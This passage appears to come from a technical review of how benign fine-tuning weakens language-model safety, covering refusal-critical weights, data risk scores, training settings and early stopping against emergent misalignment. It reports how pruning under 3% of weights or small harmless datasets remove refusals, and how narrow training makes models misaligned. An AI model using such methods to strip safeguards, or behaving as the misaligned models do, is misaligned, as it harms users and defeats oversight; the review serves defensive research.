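where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the model makes the training token more likely than the aligned model did. With $\beta_t = 2$, which they used for tokens two to five, doubling a token's probability cuts its weight to 0.4. With $\beta_t = 0.1$, used after the fifth token, the weight is still 0.97.

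| Training data for Llama-2-7B-Chat | Unsafe before | Ordinary fine-tuning | First five tokens protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| SamSum dialogue summaries | 1.5% | 23.4% | 3.2% |
| Database queries (SQL) | 1.5% | 15.4% | 3.2% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 1.5% | 3.3% | 2.0% |

Task performance stayed close to that of ordinary fine-tuning, except in mathematics, where accuracy was 37.4% instead of 41.7%. Gemma-1.1-7B-IT lost almost no safety on these datasets, so it couldn't be used to test the method.

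These results fit the late-layer account, because a change in the last layers can change how the answer begins. They don't confirm it, since Guo and colleagues applied the lens and the patches only at the first position.

Newer work suggests that shallow alignment isn't inevitable. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged form of preference training suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that the signal of harm in a model's internal state can become clearer as a harmful answer goes on. This signal appears when a program inserts the template tokens that normally open an assistant's turn. A model can therefore continue a harmful answer even though its internal state indicates that the answer is harmful.

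### Weights that refusals need

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) scored each weight in Llama-2 chat models by how much removing it would change the loss on refusals, and separately on ordinary instructions. Removing the weights that mattered most for refusals also severely reduced the model's general ability. When they kept the weights that mattered most for ordinary instructions, removing less than 3% of the model's weights eliminated nearly all refusals, while average accuracy on six other tasks fell from 58% but stayed above 50%. They counted any answer without a typical refusal phrase as unsafe, so some of these answers may have been useless rather than harmful.

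It would be natural to protect the critical weights during fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues froze them and trained the rest on Alpaca.

| Weights frozen | Unsafe after 10 examples | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Fine-tuning on 50 harmless examples removed most refusals even with two-thirds of the weights frozen. Fine-tuning can therefore undo refusals by changing weights other than the ones they depend on. Wei and colleagues suggest that it creates new pathways that bypass the original refusal mechanism.

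### No separate subspace for safety

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for safety-related directions in weight space instead of individual weights. In five Llama and Qwen models, they subtracted the base model's weights from the aligned model's and took the leading directions of the difference as a candidate safety subspace. If those directions were specific to safety, removing them from a later update should remove harm without affecting useful learning.

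It didn't. When they trained on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples and then removed the leading directions from the update, harmfulness and mathematical skill fell together. Updates from purely useful and purely harmful data also had equal shares of their size in the candidate subspace. To compare two updates directly, Ponkshe and colleagues measured the overlap between their leading directions,

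$$\mathrm{MSO} = \frac{\|Q_1^\top Q_2\|_F^2}{\min(k_1, k_2)},$$

where the columns of $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are the $k_1$ and $k_2$ leading directions. The score is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 if one contains the other. In aligned models, the useful and harmful updates overlapped more with each other than either did with the alignment update.

Wei and colleagues did separate safety from ability, but they did so by deleting parts of a finished model, which shows what refusals need. Ponkshe and colleagues filtered later updates, which shows what fine-tuning changes, so the two results only seem to contradict each other. The failed freezing experiment is also evidence about what fine-tuning changes, and on that question the two papers agree.

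The conflict with the idea of a sensitive subspace is also weaker than it looks. The argument of Springer and colleagues requires only that a few directions strongly affect alignment, and those directions may affect other skills too. Ponkshe and colleagues in fact found that the leading alignment directions had an unusually strong effect on both useful and harmful behaviour. Their results do suggest that a defence that deletes such directions from every update would also impair useful learning.

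They found no separate region in the activations either. Harmful prompts shared at least as many leading directions with mathematics problems as with other harmful prompts. That doesn't rule out the single refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues reported. If two sets of activations shared 99 of their 100 leading directions, the overlap would be 0.99, but refusal could still depend on the remaining one.

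### Preserved losses and a collapsed guard

Bach and colleagues conclude, more hopefully than most, that fine-tuning leaves the geometry of safety largely intact. They computed the loss on each harmful text before and after fine-tuning and found correlations between 0.85 and 0.99 in three models, compared with −0.47 to 0.86 on other kinds of data. Yet Llama-3.1-8B's rate of harmful responses rose from 1.4% to 25.5% after LoRA fine-tuning on Dolly.

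Both results can hold because a correlation ignores the overall level. If every harmful text became more probable by the same factor, the correlation would be exactly 1. Loss on harmful text is also a poor stand-in for refusal. In the paper's comparison of repair methods, 22% of responses were still harmful after using the method that raised this loss the most. So the high correlations don't contradict the evidence of lost refusals, but they are weak evidence that the mechanism behind refusals has survived.

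Guard models, which screen requests before another model sees them, provide the starkest apparent evidence against the idea that recognition of harm survives fine-tuning. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues fine-tuned three of them on 2,000 Alpaca examples (*When Safety Geometry Collapses*, 2026). Granite Guardian's refusals fell from 85% to 0%, and the difference between its internal representations of harmful and harmless prompts vanished.

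But the fine-tuned guard didn't comply with harmful requests either. On a test of only 20 prompts, keyword scoring classed all of its answers as ambiguous. Its final-layer activations had become nearly identical for every prompt, which suggests a general breakdown or even a numerical fault. Hossain and colleagues report no test of its other abilities that could show whether the damage was general. The other guards kept much of their internal structure. LlamaGuard's refusals rose from one prompt in 20 to three, while WildGuard's fell from seven to one. On four larger benchmarks, WildGuard's unsafe rate rose from 9.2% to 17.1%.

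Whether the damage arises in the last layers is still disputed. If it does, freezing their MLP matrices during benign fine-tuning should preserve most refusals, while freezing the same number of matrices in the middle of the network should not. Wei and colleagues' results give a reason to expect that fine-tuning would erode refusals through other weights instead. However, they froze weights scattered through an older model, so the experiment is still worth running.

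## Judging training data before fine-tuning

If developers could estimate from the data alone how much alignment a model would lose, they could review the riskiest examples or choose a different model before paying for a training run. Content filters don't provide that estimate. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) ran two moderation tools on ordinary examples that had badly weakened a model's refusals. The tools gave these examples much lower toxicity scores than openly harmful data, because the text itself wasn't toxic. Researchers therefore design screening methods to measure how an example would change the model.

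### Comparing gradients

If a model takes one gradient step on a training example $z$, the log-probability of another answer $z'$ rises by about $\eta \langle g(z), g(z') \rangle$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, turned this into a risk score. They paired 10 harmful requests with compliant answers and again with refusals, then averaged the gradients of each set:

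$$R(z) = \langle g(z), g_{\text{harm}} \rangle - \langle g(z), g_{\text{safe}} \rangle.$$

The ranking uses only the first 10 tokens of each answer and scales every gradient to length 1, because short answers otherwise dominated it. Ignoring that scaling, $R(z)$ estimates how much a training step on example $z$ raises the log-odds of complying.

The refusal term is essential. If a step raises the log-probability of compliant answers by 0.3 and that of refusals by 0.4, the first term alone flags the example, even though the odds have moved towards refusal. When He and colleagues left out the refusal term, the ranking on Dolly was reversed. Training on the 100 lowest-ranked examples led to 47.9% unsafe answers, compared with 4.9% for the 100 highest-ranked.

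The next table shows the results with both terms for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which gave no unsafe answers to the 520 AdvBench requests before fine-tuning. GPT-3.5 was the judge, and each figure is an average over five seeds.

| Source of the 100 examples | Highest-ranked | Random | Lowest-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 66.5% | 13.0% | 3.8% |
| Dolly | 53.3% | 8.2% | 17.5% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 53.4% | 41.0% | 19.4% |

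The score identified damaging examples in all three datasets but was less reliable at identifying safe ones. On Dolly, the lowest-ranked examples seemed more damaging than random ones, but the results varied so much between seeds that this may be due to chance. A version that needs less computation compares the model's final hidden state on each example with its hidden states on harmful examples. It worked on Alpaca but ranked the mathematics problems backwards. Fine-tuning on the highest-ranked problems led to 18.3% unsafe answers, compared with 47.3% for the lowest-ranked.

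Many of the high-risk examples were lists or calculations. To test whether format mattered, He and colleagues rewrote the answers of 100 random Alpaca examples as lists, and the rate of unsafe answers after training rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. A reviewer who checks only a dataset's topics would miss the risk from its format.

Guan and colleagues dropped the reference examples altogether. They started from an example's influence on its own loss, which is the squared length of its gradient:

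$$I(z) = \langle g(z), g(z) \rangle = \|g(z)\|^2.$$

$I(z)$ is large when the model gives the answer a low probability. More than 90% of the examples with the highest $I(z)$ had very short answers, so the revised score, $\ln(I(z)+1) + \ln(n+1)$, also increases with the number of tokens $n$ in the answer.

They also tested Llama-2-7B-Chat and had GPT-4 rate its answers to 330 harmful prompts from 1 to 5. Training on the 100 highest-scoring examples gave a mean rating of 3.47 for Alpaca and 3.71 for Dolly, compared with 1.13 and 1.21 for random examples. The method of He and colleagues gave 3.52 and 3.40, so the reference examples seemed to add little.

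But the length of a gradient doesn't show its direction, so an unusually worded refusal can score as high as an unusually worded compliant answer, even though the two would push the model in opposite directions. The main comparison also leaves out the lowest-scoring examples, which are the ones a developer would want to keep.

### Measuring drift towards an unsafe model

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, replaced the handful of reference gradients with whole training runs. They trained one copy of the model with DPO on 10,000 safety preferences and another on 3,000 unsafe examples from either the Aegis or the BeaverTails collection. Subtracting the original parameters $\theta_0$ from each copy gave a safety direction and a danger direction. The drift of a later run along a direction $V$ is

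$$p(t) = \Big\langle \theta_t - \theta_0, \frac{V}{\|V\|} \Big\rangle.$$

When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples, drift along the danger direction rose from 0 to about 6 while a reward model's average safety rating fell only from 5.0 to 4.0. The drift then slowed, but the rating fell below 1.0. Drift along the safety direction stayed near zero. The danger drift rose steadily in all six pairings of three models with Dolly and Alpaca, so it might give an early warning during training, though they propose no threshold for stopping.

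They conclude that models lose safety because they drift in dangerous directions. Moving the models along the danger direction did make them less safe. But that direction comes from supervised fine-tuning, while the safety direction comes from DPO. Two supervised runs may share a component unrelated to danger, such as learning to answer in the style of a dataset. The overlap that Ponkshe and colleagues found between useful and harmful updates makes this plausible. A third direction, from supervised training on safe answers to the same unsafe prompts, would show how much of the drift is specific to danger.

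The risk score for a single example applies the same idea to one gradient step. For each weight matrix $m$ that LoRA changes, let $u_m(z)$ be the update from example $z$, scaled to length 1, and let $\hat V$ be a direction scaled to length 1. The score is

$$R(z) = \sum_m \Big( \langle u_m(z), \hat V_{\text{danger},m} \rangle - \langle u_m(z), \hat V_{\text{safety},m} \rangle \Big).$$

The score works well only if the model is in a state where a small move along the direction changes safety a lot. For the danger term, Wang and colleagues took checkpoints in that state from trial runs of benign fine-tuning. The runs lasted about 6,250 steps, and the checkpoints came from between steps 4,050 and 6,150. The method therefore requires most of a training run, plus safety tests along the way, before it can score any data. However, one trial run can serve several datasets. For two of the three models,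 Wang and colleagues scored Alpaca using checkpoints from a run on Dolly.

### How well the rankings predict damage

Wang and colleagues tested several scores by using each one to sort examples into five groups of 1,000, from highest to lowest risk, and training a separate model on each group. They used the same three models and two datasets, and used Llama Guard 3 to judge answers to the CategoricalHarmfulQA benchmark. The baselines included a reward model that rates the safety of the training text itself, and LARF, which compares each example's hidden states with those of safe and unsafe examples, at a layer that strongly affects refusals. The gap below is the rate of unsafe answers for the highest-risk group minus the rate for the lowest-risk group, averaged over the six model-dataset pairings.

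| Score | Average gap | Pairings in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Drift, BeaverTails direction | 55.3 points | 5 of 6 |
| Drift, Aegis direction | 44.5 points | 5 of 6 |
| Reward model | 43.8 points | 1 of 6 |
| LARF | 33.8 points | 0 of 6 |
| Gradient similarity (He and colleagues) | 6.7 points | 1 of 6 |
| Gradient length (Guan and colleagues) | 6.5 points | 0 of 6 |
| Hidden-state similarity (He and colleagues) | 0.6 points | 0 of 6 |

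The drift score ordered the middle groups much better than the others did, but the Aegis version was barely better than the reward model at separating the extremes. Because a reward model also needs no gradients or trial run, it is a sensible first check.

The comparison probably makes the drift score look better than it is. In at least three of the 12 configurations, Wang and colleagues did not use the most sensitive checkpoint. They explain that they skipped it when its scores predicted damage inconsistently, but a developer screening new data would not have those results to guide the choice. The paper's version of gradient similarity also subtracts two refusal terms instead of one, so a component that all the gradients share no longer cancels. The tables also omit the spread between seeds.

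One model trained on a middle-risk group of Alpaca examples gave unsafe answers 18.7% of the time on CategoricalHarmfulQA but 76.0% of the time on AdvBench, more than the 70.0% for the highest-risk group. Unless the 76.0% is a misprint, a risk ranking that looks right on one benchmark can also be wrong on another.

The two teams also got different results for short answers. Guan and colleagues found that training on answers of fewer than four tokens made Llama-2 much more harmful. In Wang and colleagues' test, Qwen3-8B gave only 1.8% unsafe answers after training on the Dolly group with the shortest answers, which averaged three tokens. The two tests used different models and judges, so they don't settle whether short answers are risky in general.

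Newer methods also cover other kinds of damage. *Concept Influence* (2026) ranks training examples by their estimated effect on traits that emerge after narrow training, such as sycophancy, then tests the ranking by retraining. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that such scores can identify data that raise or lower misalignment, but that the most influential examples differed between models.

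### Similarity to the alignment data

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, compare the new data with the data that aligned the model in the first place. For an alignment example $a$ and a fine-tuning dataset $D$, they compute

$$\mathrm{sim}(a, D) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{z \in D} \cos\big(f(a), f(z)\big),$$

where $f$ is the final hidden state of the answer's last token in a chat model without safety training. Their hypothesis is that safety training on data close to the later task is easier to undo.

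They built their own aligned models from Llama-2 base models because companies rarely publish alignment data. They trained each model to refuse harmful requests, using the alignment examples most similar to the later fine-tuning task, the least similar ones or a random selection. They then fine-tuned each model on that task and tested it on the harmful prompts from the 2023 experiments. These are the rates of unsafe answers for models trained on 5,000 alignment examples and for models trained on the full set of about 7,700.

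| Model and task | Most similar | Random | Least similar | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, Alpaca | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% | 32.3% |
| 7B, SamSum | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% | 29.7% |
| 13B, Alpaca | 52.8% | 53.3% | 48.7% | 38.0% |
| 13B, SamSum | 80.3% | 76.3% | 70.0% | 53.3% |

The least similar data produced a safer model than the most similar data in all four rows, and in four more runs with only 1,000 alignment examples. This consistency is the best evidence for the hypothesis, because a single 5-point difference could easily be noise with roughly 300 test prompts. In the 13B models, part of the difference existed before fine-tuning, when the average rates were 16.7% for the most similar data and 10.3% for the least similar. Using all the alignment data helped more than using a selected subset.

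This method ranks aligned models for a given dataset, so it suits a company that offers several models for fine-tuning and knows how it aligned each one. It doesn't identify the risky examples in a customer's data.

### The trade-off in theory

In *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) derive bounds for a developer who mixes safety examples into fine-tuning. The developer minimizes the task loss plus $\lambda$ times the loss on the safety examples. The original alignment data, with prompts $\mathcal{D}_s$ and answers $\mu_s$, may be unavailable, so the safety examples come from a substitute dataset with prompts $\hat{\mathcal{D}}$ and answers $\hat\mu$. The task data have prompts $\mathcal{D}_f$ and answers $\mu_f$.

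The safety gap $G_s$ is the expected KL divergence from the original safe answers to the model's answers, and the capability gap $G_f$ is the same quantity for the task. The bound on safety is

$$G_s = O\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\right) + O\big(\|\hat{\mathcal{D}} - \mathcal{D}_s\|_{TV}\big) + O\big(\mathbb{E}\,\|\mu_s - \hat\mu\|_{TV}\big) + O\big(\mathbb{E}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu_s \,\|\, \hat\mu)\big),$$

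where $TV$ denotes total variation, a distance between distributions based on the absolute differences in their probabilities. A heavier weight on safety shrinks the first term, and a stand-in that resembles the original alignment data shrinks the rest. The bound on capability is

$$G_f \leq \lambda \sum_{x \,\in\, \text{overlap}} \hat{\mathcal{D}}(x)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat\mu(x) \,\|\, \mu_f(x)\big),$$

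where the sum covers only prompts that occur in both the safety data and the task data. This is the context overlap. Suppose 10% of the safety prompts also occur in the task data, and the safety answers refuse them 90% of the time but the task answers only 60%. The capability gap is then at most $0.1 \times 0.226\,\lambda$, or about $0.023\,\lambda$ nats.

The proofs assume that training finds the best possible parameters. They also require a lower bound on the probability of every answer, although the paper states only an upper bound. Finally, they assume that a single setting of the parameters can match the task answers on task prompts and the safety answers on all other prompts.

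With no shared prompts, the capability bound is zero for any $\lambda$, so a developer could weight safety as heavily as desired without losing capability. Harmless datasets contain few harmful requests, so the theory gives little reason to expect an unavoidable trade-off for them. The measured safety losses are consistent with this, because ordinary fine-tuning includes no safety data, so $\lambda$ is zero and the theory no longer bounds the loss of safety. The theory also assumes a perfectly flexible model, which excludes the spillover between different prompts through which harmless data reduce safety.

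The paper states that more context overlap leads to less safety, but the overlap term appears only in the capability bound. Overlap reduces safety if the developer lowers $\lambda$ to recover performance on the task. The theory and Hsiung and colleagues' results can both be right about similarity, though they may look inconsistent, because they concern different data. The theory supports using safety examples that resemble the original alignment data, whereas Hsiung and colleagues favour task data that don't.

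A further bound covers developers who instead keep the parameters within a distance $\epsilon$ of the aligned model $\theta_s$:

$$G_s(\theta) \leq G_s(\theta_s) + L_s\,\epsilon.$$

Here $L_s$ limits how fast the safety loss can change with distance from $\theta_s$, in any direction. It doesn't depend on the fine-tuning data, so we can't use this bound to rank datasets.

Chen, Shen and colleagues aligned Llama-2-7B on Orca, a collection of general instructions that stood in for safety data. As the theory predicts, a dataset of code changes, which overlaps little with Orca, had the smallest capability gap. But they measured only log loss, so the experiments don't show what happens to refusals.

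### What each method needs

| Method | Access to the model | Reference data | Trial run | What it ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | Gradients | Unsafe answers and refusals | No | Examples |
| Hidden-state similarity | Hidden states | Unsafe answers | No | Examples |
| Gradient length | Gradients | None | No | Examples |
| Reward model | None | None | No | Examples |
| Drift score | Weights and gradients | Thousands of unsafe examples and safety preferences | Yes, plus two reference runs | Examples |
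| Similarity to alignment data | Hidden states of a model without safety training | The alignment data | No | Aligned models for one dataset |
| Trade-off bounds | None | Distributions that nobody knows exactly | No | Nothing directly |

This section omits the overlap score of Springer and colleagues because computing it requires the finished fine-tuning update. A developer without the target model's weights can try scoring the data on another model. Drift scores computed on Qwen3-8B correctly ranked the five groups of training data by how often Qwen3-32B gave unsafe responses after fine-tuning, with rates falling from 28.9% in the first group to 2.0% in the last.

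There is little evidence that whole datasets can be ranked by averaging the scores of their individual examples. He et al. report average gradient similarities to harmful data of 0.05 for lists, 0.01 for GSM8K and −0.04 for random Alpaca examples. After training on 100 examples of each, the rates of unsafe answers were 39.4%, 41.0% and 13.0%, respectively. The random examples had the lowest score and did the least damage, but a negative similarity should mean that harmful answers become less likely, and the rate still rose from zero.

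### Why low-risk data can still do damage

A ranking is relative, so the lowest-risk examples in a risky dataset may still be risky. Fine-tuning on the safest-looking mathematics problems raised Llama-2's rate of unsafe answers from 0% to 19.4%. When Wang and colleagues used scores from Qwen3-8B to sort data for Llama-3.1-8B, the lowest-risk group still led to 28.0% unsafe answers. Guo and colleagues' low-conflict subsets pushed the rate above 50%. By contrast, *DataShield* (2026), which scores examples by how far they shift the model's hidden states towards compliance, reports that models trained on its 1,000 lowest-risk examples were safer than the original models. That result is limited to particular models and datasets, and it doesn't establish a score below which data are safe.

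The amount of data matters as well. When Wang and colleagues increased the Alpaca data for Qwen3-8B from 3,000 to 50,000 examples, the final drift along the danger direction grew from about 8 to about 12 and the safety rating fell from 3.8 to −0.3. Small shifts from each example can add up, so a good result with 1,000 low-risk examples is weak evidence that 50,000 would be safe.

Scoring examples individually also misses interactions between them. Hsiung and colleagues found that 100 Alpaca examples from one cluster of similar questions did more damage than the 100 examples most similar to harmful data, so a dataset's diversity affects the outcome. A gradient at one checkpoint describes only the next training step, so it misses any damage that curvature causes later.

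Filtering can also remove the benefit the developer wanted from the data. In He and colleagues' mathematics test, fine-tuning on random examples raised accuracy from 18.4% to 21.0%, while fine-tuning on the lowest-risk examples raised it only to 19.2%. With 500 test questions, the difference may be noise, but a developer should check for this effect.

Risk scores are most useful for deciding which examples people should read first. A short trial run at the planned settings, using a random sample of the remaining data, can then catch some interactions that the scores miss. Comparing the log-odds of refusal before and after that run is more sensitive than counting unsafe answers.

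## Choosing training settings and deciding when to stop

The same data can damage a model's alignment several times more under some training settings than under others, and a single run can produce both safe and unsafe checkpoints. After choosing the data, a developer still has to decide how fast to train, how close to keep the model to its starting point, and which checkpoint to release.

### Learning rate and batch size

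Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* that poor settings often cause the safety loss after benign fine-tuning, and that the loss isn't a necessary result of learning a new task. They fine-tuned the older Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, varying the learning rate, batch size and number of gradient accumulation steps. With gentler settings, they trained for more epochs (passes through the data) so that the model would still learn.

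With ordinary settings, 16.0% of the model's answers to harmful AdvBench requests counted as unsafe because they lacked a standard refusal phrase. The best settings cut that to 4.6% and raised the score on MT-Bench, a 10-point test of instruction following, from 4.46 to 4.89. When the model was fine-tuned on Alpaca, the best settings lowered the unsafe rate from 18.5% to 8.1%, but the MT-Bench score also fell, from 4.98 to 4.67. Matching refusal phrases is a crude test, though ratings by a GPT-4o judge put the methods in the same order.

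These settings overlap in their effects. One pass through Dolly's 14,400 examples takes 1,800 updates with a batch size of 8 but 225 with a batch size of 64. The size of an AdamW step depends mostly on the learning rate, so the larger batch, which takes fewer steps, also limits how far the model's weights can move. Gradient accumulation adds up the gradients of several small batches before each update, which is equivalent to using a larger batch.

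The next table compares ordinary fine-tuning on Dolly with the tuned settings and with weight averaging, the method Kim and colleagues propose. The figures here are the percentages of answers that a language-model judge rated unsafe.

| Model | AdvBench, ordinary | Tuned | Averaged | WildJailbreak, ordinary | Tuned | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 16.0 | 4.6 | 2.5 | 57.5 | 48.9 | 37.3 |
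| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.5 | 13.3 | 3.1 | 83.1 | 66.7 | 70.6 |
| Phi-3-3B | 49.0 | 18.3 | 1.5 | 80.0 | 65.7 | 49.4 |

Tuning helped much less on WildJailbreak, whose prompts try to get around a model's refusals. The comparison is with ordinary fine-tuning, not the original models, so it doesn't show how much of that weakness fine-tuning caused. The tuned Llama model also did worse on harmless prompts from the same collection (74.8% against 80.5%), so it may simply have refused more often.

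The choice of data still matters. A model fine-tuned on 15,000 examples from Orca, another instruction dataset, gave no unsafe answers on AdvBench, and with 50,000 examples only 0.19% of answers were unsafe.

### Holding the model near its starting point

Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the parameters and updates it after each training step:

$$\theta_{\text{EMA}} \leftarrow \eta\,\theta_{\text{EMA}} + (1-\eta)\,\theta_t.$$

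Here $\eta$ is the weight on the old average, not the learning rate. Kim and colleagues credit the method with retaining safety knowledge from the original model, but the printed formula can't do that over a long run. After $t$ steps, the original parameters have a weight of $\eta^t$ in the average, which for $\eta = 0.25$ is about one millionth after ten steps. If training continued from the averaged copy instead, the averaging would only make every step a quarter shorter. The method did well in their tests, so the code may do something that the formula leaves out.

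Penalizing the squared distance from the original parameters barely helped. The unsafe rate was 14.4% on Dolly and didn't change on Alpaca. This fits the idea that alignment depends on a few sensitive directions in parameter space, because the penalty resists movement equally in all directions.

Gradient clipping, which shortens unusually long gradients, lowered the rate on Dolly to 9.6%. All these runs used AdamW, so they don't show whether another optimizer would preserve refusals better.

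LoRA gave 3.7%, about as low as full fine-tuning with the best settings. But LoRA doesn't guarantee protection. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, it protected refusals much better after 100 examples than after 5,000. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) trained four models on three narrow datasets, including insecure code and bad medical advice. The average rate of misaligned answers rose with LoRA's rank, from 7% at rank 4 to 23% at rank 16 and 29% at rank 128. They used one seed for each combination, and a low-rank model may also have learned less of the task.

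SafeLoRA is a variant that works on the finished update. Like Ponkshe and colleagues, it derives a safety subspace from the difference between aligned and base weights, but it projects the update onto that subspace if the two are too dissimilar. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that SafeLoRA usually made Llama models safer but less accurate. On science questions, for example, the harm rate of the safest version of Llama-3.2-1B fell from 10.8% to 6.0%, and its accuracy dropped from 55.4% to 46.3%. On the same task, SafeLoRA made Qwen-3-8B both less accurate and slightly more harmful.

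### Adding safety examples

Rehearsal mixes safety examples into the fine-tuning data. In Kim and colleagues' tests, it lowered the unsafe rate to 4.8% on Dolly and 9.8% on Alpaca, close to what adjusting the training settings achieved without any safety data.

A stricter method, A-GEM, uses the safety examples to correct each update. Let $g$ be the gradient on the new data and $g_s$ the average gradient on stored safety examples. If $g \cdot g_s$ is negative, the step would raise the safety loss, so A-GEM removes the conflicting part:

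$$g \leftarrow g - \frac{g \cdot g_s}{\|g_s\|^2}\, g_s.$$

This brought the unsafe rate down to 0.6% on Dolly and 2.3% on Alpaca. But the MT-Bench score fell from 4.46 to 3.81 on Dolly and from 4.98 to 4.16 on Alpaca, a larger drop than rehearsal caused. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) also treats the loss of safety as forgetting and adapts several such methods to mathematics, sentiment and code data.

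For narrow data that cause emergent misalignment, a KL penalty may be more useful. Soligo et al. (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that a model could learn bad behaviour only in the domain of the training data, but that learning it generally gave a lower training loss and was more stable. Adding a KL loss made the model learn the narrow version. Constraints can also stop working as training continues. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) penalized selected internal features, which worked for one epoch, but misalignment returned with further training.

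### More epochs don't always mean more damage

A later checkpoint can be safer than the earliest adequate one, because damage does not always grow with training. Vishnubhotla and colleagues ran LoRA for five epochs on harmless tasks with checkable answers, and harmfulness generally rose in the first and second epochs and then fell. By the end, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before fine-tuning, and only the smallest model was more harmful on average. The last checkpoint was usually also the most accurate.

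Nobody has explained the recovery, and some of the early peaks came from judges misreading incoherent answers. Even so, a developer who stopped after one epoch as a precaution might have released the least aligned checkpoint of the run.

### When emergent misalignment appears

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, make the strongest case for stopping early. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models of 4 billion to 671 billion parameters on the insecure code from the original study of emergent misalignment. They trained the open models with LoRA for one epoch (about 40 steps), most of them with two seeds. For comparison, they also trained each model on secure code.

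The test had 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". Each model completed every sentence three times, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. Its ratings matched a second judge's only moderately. The misalignment score is the secure-code model's mean rating minus the insecure-code model's, so it excludes any damage caused by training on code in general.

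GPT-4o again became misaligned. Of the 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B had a significant gap with both seeds. Three others had one with a single seed:

| Model | Gap, first seed | Gap, second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671B) | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99, not significant | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base (671B) | 1.34, not significant | 2.29 |
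| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34, not significant | 1.00 |

Larger models tended to have larger gaps, with a correlation of 0.67 across 13 models. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest a threshold at around 200 billion parameters, but the threshold can apply only to training on insecure code, because *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports the effect in a model with 0.5 billion parameters trained on other data, and Schreiber and Goldstein found it in all 12 open models after training on reckless medical advice.

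Next, they examined checkpoints (saved models) from each run. They measured each checkpoint's task progress as the share of the run's total gain in writing insecure code made by that point. For each of the seven runs that ended with a significant gap, they treated the latest checkpoint without a significant gap as safe.

| Model and seed | Last "safe" step of 40 | Task progress |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first | 8 | 93.3% |
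| DeepSeek-V3.1, second | 8 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, second | 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, first | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, second | 12 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base, second | 32 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, second | 28 | 87.2% |

On average, the runs had made 93% of the progress by these checkpoints. Stopping there lost less than 10% of the progress in five of the seven runs, and a quarter of it in the worst case.

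OpenAI doesn't give customers intermediate checkpoints of GPT-4o, so Schreiber and Goldstein lowered its learning rate to 3% of the default instead. In a single run, this shrank the gap from 2.38 points to 0.56, while the model kept 97.7% of its task performance.

### What counted as safe

A checkpoint without a significant gap may still be misaligned. With its first seed, Llama-3.1-70B had a gap of 0.99, close to the 1.02 that counted as misalignment in Qwen3-235B, but it wasn't labeled misaligned because its p-value was 0.051. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had a gap of 1.34 with a p-value of 0.205, which implies a standard error of about one point. With that much noise, the test would miss most gaps of the size found in Qwen3-235B.

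The rule also looks better when the test is weak. Noisier measurements make a gap harder to detect, so the last checkpoint without a significant gap comes later, and stopping early appears to sacrifice less.

Stopping early may hide misalignment without preventing it. Under hostile prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave 43% to 48% misaligned answers, close to the fully trained model's 52% to 53% and well above the 21% to 27% of the version trained on secure code. Early stopping appears to have helped DeepSeek-V3.1 more. When a system prompt told it to be evil, 45% of the early-stopped model's answers were misaligned, compared with 74% for the fully trained model and 36% for the one trained on secure code.

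### Where stopping early fails

Reckless medical advice was a harder case. One model had no safe checkpoint. In the other 11, the last safe checkpoint came within the first four steps, when the training loss had completed on average only 38.6% of its eventual fall, and in none of them had it completed 90%. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that medical advice overlaps with test questions about harm and safety, so learning the task partly means failing the test.

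Truthfulness declined on a different timeline, so a checkpoint that preserves one property can come too late to preserve another. After medical training, seven of the 12 models did worse on TruthfulQA, and four of those had a safe checkpoint with at least 90% of the total reduction in loss. After code training, TruthfulQA scores fell significantly in 13 runs. Early stopping avoided the fall in 11 of them with almost no effect on task learning, but in the other two, truthfulness fell before the model had learned much of the task.

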